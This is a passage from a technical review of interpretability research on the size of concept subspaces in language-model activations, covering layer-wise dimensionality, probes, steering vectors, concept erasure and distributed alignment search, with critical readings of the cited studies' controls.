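Each layer contributes only one difference of means, so additional singular vectors describe how that difference changes direction with depth. Their k therefore doesn't measure the size of the concept subspace at one layer. Longer differences have more influence on the singular vectors, and activations tend to grow with depth, so the first singular vector probably fits later layers better. This makes a low AUC in early layers weak evidence that concreteness is spread over more dimensions there. A nonlinear regression trained separately at each layer already gave different average scores to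 literal and figurative uses at layer 2. Testing each layer with its own difference of means would show whether one direction is also enough in early layers.

The shared direction carried over well to other texts. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.96 on four datasets of idioms and metaphors that it was not trained on. Classifiers trained on the full activations for each dataset reached 0.95 to 0.99. The gap was larger on a dataset of metonymy, where a word stands for something associated with it, such as a city for its government. There the shared direction reached 0.86 and the classifier 0.96.

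### Scores that rise and level off

A concept with many values should benefit from more dimensions, because a single direction can only arrange them along a line. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested this with 18 reasoning patterns, such as modus ponens and set intersection. They wrote three examples of each pattern in each of six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps) and ran the resulting 324 texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

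At each layer, they averaged the activations for each pattern over all its forms and examples, and took the leading k principal components of the 18 averages. The class means can span at most 17 dimensions. The score was the rank correlation between the distances separating pairs of texts in the subspace and an ideal pattern, in which two texts are close if they share a reasoning pattern and far apart otherwise:

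| Components k | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.261 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| 17 | 0.323 | 0.374 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the patterns occupy about five to ten dimensions. However, this score cannot reach 1, because the ideal pattern has only two values and the distances have many. If a share p of the pairs have the same reasoning pattern, the maximum is √(3p(1 − p)). Here 2,754 of the 52,326 pairs match, so p = 0.053 and the maximum is about 0.39. Llama's score of 0.374 is 97% of that. The curve may therefore level off because the score is already near its maximum, even if later components still help to separate the patterns.

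The high scores may also be partly due to the large number of dimensions. Yuan and Su computed the averages from the same texts they used for scoring, with only 18 texts per pattern and thousands of dimensions. Each text shifts its group's average towards itself, so even random groups of texts would cluster somewhat after projection. Rebuilding the subspace from shuffled labels would measure how much this effect contributes to the score.

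Building the subspace from some patterns and scoring others avoids this problem. When Yuan and Su built it from nine patterns and scored the other nine, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.33 in the three models they list, out of a possible 0.53. The subspace therefore partly generalizes to new patterns, but the in-sample scores exaggerate how cleanly it separates them.

They also trained probes to identify the pattern from texts in one form and tested them on another form. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 53.9% with the full activation and 71.9% with ten components. Each probe had only three training examples per pattern, so discarding uninformative dimensions should improve accuracy considerably. Some of the improvement may instead come from data leakage, because the ten components were derived partly from the test texts.

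### How size and separability change with depth

Comparisons between layers are harder to interpret because the experimenter does not control the size, and many other properties of the activations change with depth. The studies also measure different kinds of size.

**All the activations.** Cho and colleagues estimated the dimension of the correct and incorrect answers pooled together. Their estimator uses the distances from each activation to its nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours inside it, which indicates two dimensions, and in a solid it multiplies the number by eight, which indicates three. If Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is the inverse of the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all j below k. In the GPT-2 family, this dimension fell with depth while AUC mostly rose:

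| Depth | GPT-2: AUC / dimension | GPT-2 Large: AUC / dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.632 / 24.3 | 0.598 / 41.2 |
| 25% | 0.648 / 18.7 | 0.661 / 28.9 |
| 50% | 0.704 / 14.2 | 0.722 / 21.4 |
| 75% | 0.670 / 11.5 | 0.768 / 14.7 |
| 100% | 0.772 / 8.9 | 0.812 / 11.8 |

Across the layers of all the models, the correlation between dimension and AUC was −0.43, so dimension accounts for 18% of the variance in AUC. The evidence that lower dimension makes correctness easier to read is weaker than this correlation suggests, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated. Cho and colleagues argue that the orientation of the subspace matters more than its dimension.

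In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, the manifold capacity of BERT's layers rose with depth for hidden words, while the radius, dimension and correlation of the classes fell. These trends reversed for visible words. The theory calculates capacity from those geometric properties, so the fact that they change together is not an independent finding. The experiment shows the direction of the changes, but not how much of the effect on capacity comes from dimension rather than radius or correlation.

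For visible words, the trend also depends on which words are sampled. Words like "the", whose part of speech is clear from the word alone, are already well separated in BERT's embeddings. For words that can be at least three different parts of speech, capacity rose with depth, because their part of speech depends on context.

The amount of training data can reverse the trend too. With visible words, a linear classifier for part of speech became more accurate with depth when trained on 80% of the data, but less accurate with depth when trained on 10%. The same activations could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which layers separate parts of speech better. This is likely because later layers add variation from the surrounding text, and a classifier needs many examples to learn to ignore it.

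**The subspace a probe needs.** Hernandez and Andreas applied their count, the fewest dimensions an MLP needs, to part of speech, the type of grammatical relation between two words, and which word another word depends on. Each cell gives the accuracy of a linear probe on BERT's full activation, followed by the number of dimensions the MLP needed:

| BERT layer | Part of speech | Type of relation | Which word it depends on |
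|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 83% / 4 | 81% / 6 | 46% / 13 |
| 1 | 89% / 5 | 88% / 6 | 59% / 17 |
| 4 | 90% / 6 | 91% / 5 | 74% / 13 |
| 8 | 91% / 7 | 92% / 5 | 80% / 13 |
| 12 | 88% / 10 | 89% / 6 | 73% / 20 |

They conclude that early layers tend to encode these properties in fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions is clearly lower in early layers for part of speech, but it hardly changes for the type of relation. The rank correlation between accuracy and subspace size over the five layers is 0.4 for part of speech, −0.9 for the type of relation and −0.2 for the last task. Five layers are far too few to estimate a correlation well, but the table does not suggest one relation that holds for all three tasks.

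The counts for ELMo, the older recurrent model, are similarly mixed. For part of speech, they were 6 in the embeddings, 5 in the first layer and 6 in the second. In the same order, they were 5, 3 and 4 for the type of relation, and 11, 13 and 21 for which word another depends on.

Training made part of speech easier to predict, and from fewer dimensions. At layer 1, the MLP needed 14 dimensions to reach 72% accuracy in an untrained BERT and five to reach 84% in the trained model. When Hernandez and Andreas gave each word a random tag instead, the MLP needed between 26 and 256 dimensions in the trained model, so the low dimension counts for real parts of speech are not a general property of BERT's activations.

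In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how 11 models represent texts on six scientific topics. They found that high-level semantic information consistently lies in low-dimensional subspaces and becomes more linearly separable in deeper layers. These findings are compatible with a subspace that grows, shrinks or stays the same size across layers, as long as it remains small. Separability also increased when a prompt called for structured reasoning, even with the same surface content, so a comparison of layers should keep the prompt fixed.

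In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the word that matched each one. Each prompt contained up to 48 worked examples, followed by a new description and an arrow. They collected the activations on the arrow for many objects and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance across objects. The number rose sharply in the middle layers, at about the depth (layers 36 to 40) where the directions with the most variance became stable from one layer to the next.

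Some increase is almost inevitable in this set-up. The arrow is the same token in every prompt, so before the first layer its activation contains no information about the object. Attention then adds information from the description, and the activations for different objects can spread out.

### Which disagreements are real

Once we separate the kinds of size, some of the apparent conflicts disappear:

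| Study | What it counts | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* | Dimensions within a class | Falls for hidden words, rises for most visible ones |
| Cho and colleagues | Local dimension of all the activations | Falls towards the best layer |
| Hernandez and Andreas | Dimensions an MLP needs | Rises for part of speech, nearly flat for type of relation |
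| Xu and colleagues | Components for 95% of the variance | Rises sharply in the middle layers |

The rising count in Llama-3.1 70B is consistent with the falling class dimension in BERT. Suppose that at an early layer all the classes have the same mean and their examples vary in the same 50 dimensions. At a later layer, the means span 100 dimensions and the examples vary in 10 others. The total rises from 50 to 110, while the within-class dimension falls from 50 to 10. Both changes could make the classes easier to separate.

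The counts by Cho and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues move in opposite directions, although both include variation within and between classes. One possible reason is that the nearest-neighbour method measures local dimension, while principal components measure how many dimensions the data span overall. A curve that bends through 100 dimensions has a local dimension of one but could need many principal components. The choice of token could also matter, because the last words of TruthfulQA answers already differ from one another at the start, while the arrow is always the same. Applying both methods to the same activations would show which explanation is right.

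The growth of the part-of-speech subspace, from four dimensions at BERT's embeddings to seven at layer 8 and ten at layer 12, is harder to explain. The accuracy target is relative to each layer's best probe, so a layer that predicts part of speech better has a higher target. This could explain the rise to seven but not the rise to ten, because accuracy is lower at layer 12 than at layer 8. Later layers may spread the same information over more directions, or mix it with other features so that the MLP needs more dimensions to recover it.

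None of these studies measures both separability and the size of the concept subspace for many concepts at every layer, with shuffled labels and an untrained model as controls. Hernandez and Andreas come closest, but they cover three tasks and only some of BERT's layers. Cho and colleagues tried different numbers of PLS components at every layer of one model, but only for one concept, correctness. With five components, AUC rose from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. The best number of components was three or four in early layers and four to eight in late ones. The increase could mean the subspace grows, but PLS can also estimate more components reliably from the same data when the signal is stronger.

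### Wider models

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes on models of different widths to tell prompts about positive emotions, such as receiving an invitation from a crush, from prompts about negative ones, such as waiting for someone who never turns up. They tested the probes on emotions absent from the training set. Probes on models wider than about 2,000 dimensions were clearly more accurate than probes on narrower ones. Teo and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that abstract concepts need a sufficiently large activation space to be linearly represented.

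The size compared here is model width, which does not directly measure how many dimensions emotion occupies. The models also differ in much more than width. They came from different families, and wider models generally have more parameters and layers. They may also differ in training text, tokenizer and architecture. Any of these differences could improve a model's representation of emotion, and a model that represents the prompts' meaning poorly would get a low probe score at any width.

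The results on answer correctness give some reason to doubt a general threshold at 2,000 dimensions. Qwen2-1.5B has a width of only 1,536, but its AUC of 0.91 is almost the same as the 0.92 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than twice as wide. The large increase in AUC is between GPT-2 Large, with a width of 1,280 and an AUC of 0.84, and Qwen2-1.5B, but Qwen2-1.5B also belongs to a newer family and is instruction-tuned. Every model in the study with fewer than a billion parameters was a base model and every larger one was instruction-tuned, so the results cannot separate the effects of scale and tuning.

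Width could still affect separability. If interference from other features were the only source of noise, and the number of active features stayed the same, increasing the width from 1,600 to 4,096 would multiply d′ by 1.6, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.91. But this effect grows smoothly with width, so it would not produce a jump at 2,000.

A fair test would be to train the same architecture at several widths, with the same text and number of layers. An experiment that needs less compute would be to project a wide model's activations onto 1,600 random dimensions and refit the emotion probe. If accuracy hardly changed, the low scores of narrow models would probably not be due to the number of dimensions available to the probe. They could still be low because narrow models learn a poorer representation during training, which only the first experiment could test.

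## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

Suppose that a model's later layers compute the log-odds of "are" against "is" as 3h₁, where h₁ is the first coordinate of an activation. The second coordinate is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so a probe can read grammatical number from it with an AUC of 1. Changing the second coordinate still has no effect on the verb. The first coordinate might contain a noisier copy of number, with an AUC of only 0.8, and yet it alone determines the output. To find out which directions a model uses, experimenters have to change the activations and observe what happens:

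| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction (steering) | Adds a multiple of a vector to the activation | Is the direction sufficient to change the behaviour? |
| Erasing a subspace | Removes the part of the activation that carries the concept | Is the subspace necessary for the behaviour? |
| Swapping a subspace | Replaces that part with the same part from another input | How few dimensions carry the effect? |

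The answer to the last question is the causal rank, the smallest number of dimensions whose swap between two inputs also swaps the output.

### What determines the effect of a direction

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by about Jv, and the total probability of the concept's tokens by about

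Cov(r, Jv) = SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where each statistic runs over the vocabulary, weighted by p.

The capacity, SD(Jv), measures how much the push changes the output. The alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures how far that change favours the concept's tokens over others. The responsiveness, SD(r), depends only on the context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.01 at q = 0.0001. Steering towards happiness can therefore fail even if the direction is right, because no happy word fits the sentence.

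Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The output was sensitive to few directions, as the participation ratio of the sensitivity had a median of 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the width. This ratio doesn't measure the size of any concept's subspace, and the sensitive directions differ between contexts, so the model may use many more overall.

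They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with these probes' weights worked 17% better in Llama and 118% better in Gemma than steering with the weights of ordinary probes. Ordinary probes seem to put much of their weight on directions that the model hardly responds to.

### Adding a direction

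A steering experiment on sentiment might go as follows:

1. Estimate a vector v from the activations for positive and negative reviews at one layer.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and replace h with h + av at that layer, where the number a sets the strength.
3. Measure the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones.
4. Repeat with random directions and with other candidates for v, at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally.

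Without the last step, a direction can look effective only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker measured the disturbance as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over neutral sentences. (KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.) They compared directions at equal disturbance, from regularised LDA to the difference of means, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

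The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and directions between them worked better than either. In 59 of 60 cases in a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

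The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why. A push along the LDA weights, (1, −0.8), also moves the second coordinate, so only 78% of the push's length lies along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that a calculation using only this component correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept.

They also steered models towards "I don't know" on questions about obscure facts. This raised abstention on answers the models were unsure of by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. Steering also corrected 3 to 11% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right, but random directions corrected 6 to 9%, so that effect had little to do with the chosen direction.

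A probe's confidence on an example is also a poor predictor of whether steering will work on it. In a medical experiment, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts the effect of steering from two measurements at each layer. One is the accuracy of the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier activation, as if the layers in between did not exist. The other is the accuracy after a small trained MLP has corrected the activation. They define three regimes:

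| Regime | Logit lens | With MLP | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Present but not aligned with the output | Low | High | Difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Aligned with the output | High | High | Difference of means works |

Billa tested the prediction on 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. The rank correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy and the largest effect of steering ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

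A second test used 20 prompts whose answer is London and 20 whose answer is Paris. In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero at the middle layer (13) and peaked at 0.20 at layer 22. In OLMo-2-1B, it was zero at the middle layer (8) and peaked at 0.60 at layer 13. Adding the London-to-Paris difference at the middle layer, a common default, left both models' completions unchanged. Adding it at the peak layer led Gemma to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France" and OLMo to name Paris as the capital of England.

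The lens is a useful check before steering towards a particular next word, but low lens accuracy at a layer doesn't show that steering there is impossible, because a change at a middle layer can take effect through the layers that follow. Sadeghi and Becker steered sentiment 44% of the way through their models, whereas Billa found a lens accuracy of zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers. High accuracy with the MLP doesn't prove that the model has worked out the answer, since the MLP might compute 2 + 5 itself. A concept that the lens misses could still be linear, in a direction that the unembedding doesn't use.

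Billa also reports that a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, although steering at early layers had no effect. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the probe apparently had to pick out prompts with one particular answer. Only 10 of the 433 prompts about sequences had that answer, so always guessing "no" would be 98% accurate on them. The probe's AUC would show whether the early layers separate the classes.

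### Erasing a subspace

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test of whether a model needs a concept:

1. Check that a probe can read the concept.
2. Erase it from the activations, pass them to the rest of the model and measure how well the model performs.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Give the model the correct labels as extra inputs, retrain the layers that follow and check whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the erasure removed more than the concept.

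"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet after this property was erased, BERT's word predictions were still 94% accurate. Erasing 12 coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy hardly correlated with how much erasure lowered prediction accuracy, though six are too few to establish much.

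INLP turned out to be a poor tool for this. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise erasure methods. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property, then after removing equally many random directions:

| Property (number of values) | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
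|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41) | 9% / 5% | 79% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 15% / 5% | 65% / 94% | 71% / 94% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 73% / 90% | 87% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

For two of the properties, INLP did less damage than random removal. INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, so little was left to predict words from. The precise methods support the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but they make coarse parts of speech look much less important. The damage beyond that of random directions was 17 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE.

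Those random directions are a lenient control, however, because removing 12 of 768 at random takes away only about 1.6% of the variance on average, and the directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. A fairer control also matches the variance, for example by drawing directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and keeping sets whose total variance is close to that of the concept subspace. Directions drawn from this Gaussian have roughly d/PR times the variance of uniformly random ones, where d is the width and PR the participation ratio of the activations. With d = 4,096 and PR = 40, they have about 100 times the variance.

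A probe can also rely on features of a correlated concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the probed concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. It happens when the correlated concept's features help classify the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin.

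When two concepts are correlated in the data used to fit the eraser, erasing one can damage a classifier that uses only the other. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation represents profession and the second gender, and that a classifier reads only the first. A gender probe trained on correlated data has the weights (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction turns the first coordinate, x, into 0.64x − 0.48y, where y is the second. Two people with x = 0.5 now score −0.16 if y = 1 and 0.80 if y = −1. The classifier treats them differently only because of the erasure, but an experimenter might conclude that it had already been using gender. Balancing the two concepts in the data used to fit the eraser reduces this risk.

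Erasing a concept at one layer may also have little effect because later layers rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. For masked words, erasure at layer 3 was among the most damaging, although probes could identify part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a concept is most separable can therefore be far from a layer where the model depends on it.

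### Swapping a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, chooses a subspace by its effect on the output. For grammatical number, it could work like this:

1. Pair a base text that calls for "is", such as "The key near the cabinets", with a source text that calls for "are", such as "The dogs in the park". Include pairs with the same number, for which the verb should not change.
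2. Choose a size k and a matrix Q whose k columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
3. Replace the base activation h_b with h_b + QQᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source activation. This swaps in the source's part within the subspace and leaves the rest alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and adjust Q by gradient descent until the base text gets the verb that fits the source's number. The model's own weights stay fixed.
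5. Score the swap on new pairs, and repeat the search for other values of k.

The causal rank is the smallest subspace size k that does about as well as the best size. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes repeating the search at each size, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version of the search that learns the size along with the subspace. Cho and colleagues used swaps to locate correctness within five dimensions. They stress that steering and erasure cannot bound the causal rank, because removing one direction can disable a mechanism that uses eight.

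Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". At layer 9, swapping 64 dimensions always had the effect expected from swapping the relation between the two words that differ, here "taxi" and "car". But 64 was the smallest size they tried, and they scored the swaps on the training data, so it is only a rough upper bound on the number of dimensions needed. They also found that the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so BERT had apparently stored the two words there, and their relation only indirectly.

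DAS can also find effects that did not come from training. In networks with random weights, it failed when the hidden layer was small but had some success when the layer was far larger than the input. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control, as are random subspaces of equal size and variance.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used a similar search with k = 1 to find a gender direction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Swapping the activations' components along a probe's direction between "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is" had little of the intended effect, consistent with the earlier puzzle about gender in GPT-2. Swapping along the direction trained for this purpose worked, even on French sentences. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method because it did much worse on ordinary web text with names and pronouns exchanged, where removing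 the difference of means still worked reasonably well.

Experimenters can also swap a subspace that they found by other means. Tang and colleagues found a subspace for relations such as countries and capitals, and swapping it redirected the model's answers. Random subspaces of equal size did not reproduce the effect, and swapping everything outside the subspace did little. But the subspace also distinguishes the answers, so the swap may have replaced "Paris" directly instead of the relation. Xu and colleagues tried subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B. The effects grew with subspace size and exceeded those of random subspaces at every size tested, so the experiment gives no clear cutoff for the number of dimensions.

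### Do separate concepts stay separate?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe for each concept predicted it accurately but was near chance on the others. Sparse autoencoder features also mostly responded to one concept each. Mueller and colleagues then tested whether each concept could be changed independently. They steered with the feature that best matched each concept and used probes on the last layer to measure the changes in all the concepts.

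Steering usually increased the intended concept but changed the others too. Selectivity, the change in the target divided by the total change in the other concepts, averaged 0.25 to 0.84 depending on the model and autoencoder. For positive sentiment, the other concepts have eight values between them, so a selectivity of 0.4 means each value changes 31% as much as the target on average. The best individual features had selectivities of up to 1.29.

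Nevertheless, the sum of the changes from steering two features separately predicted the change from steering both, with an R² of at least 0.98. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features can occupy separate subspaces and still affect the same concepts. But additivity is weak evidence for separate subspaces, because the effects of any two changes to the activations add up if the later layers are roughly linear.

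The earlier example with cats and happiness shows how steering can be unselective even when the probes are good. The model adds (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for happiness, and the weights (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two concepts without interference. Adding the happiness probe's weights, (0, 1), raises the happiness reading by 1 but also lowers the cat reading by 1. Adding the concept direction for happiness, (1, 1), changes only the happiness reading. The study steered with autoencoder features, so it did not test how selective steering with the probes' weights or differences of means would have been.

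### When causal rank and probe-based size agree

Suppose that the paired inputs differ only in the concept, that their differences span an s-dimensional space, and that the later layers act approximately as the linear map J. A swap then has to reproduce the effect of J on that space. The causal rank equals s unless J maps some direction in the space to zero, in which case it is smaller. The two sizes should therefore agree when the model responds to every independent way in which the concept's values differ.

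Verbal number comes close to this ideal, since Guerner and colleagues could control the verb form in English models by swapping a single direction. Where the sizes differ, the direction of the gap suggests what to check:

| Gap | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-based size is larger | The model holds copies of the concept that it does not use | Swap only the extra dimensions |
| | The count includes noise or correlated features | Repeat the count with shuffled labels and balanced data |
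| | The tested behaviour uses only part of the concept | Measure another behaviour |
| Causal rank is larger | The concept's direction differs between contexts | Run DAS separately in each context |
| | The swap carries other information, such as word identity | Swap between inputs that share the concept's value but differ in other ways |

The guarding rank is 1 for any yes/no concept, so a causal rank of 3 doesn't contradict it. The right comparison for the causal rank is the number of dimensions spanned by the differences between matched pairs, after allowing for noise.

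Swapping the whole activation is also worthwhile before searching for a subspace. If the output does not change, the behaviour does not depend on how the two activations differ at that layer and token. The concept may still affect the output through another token, or through a later layer that computes it again.
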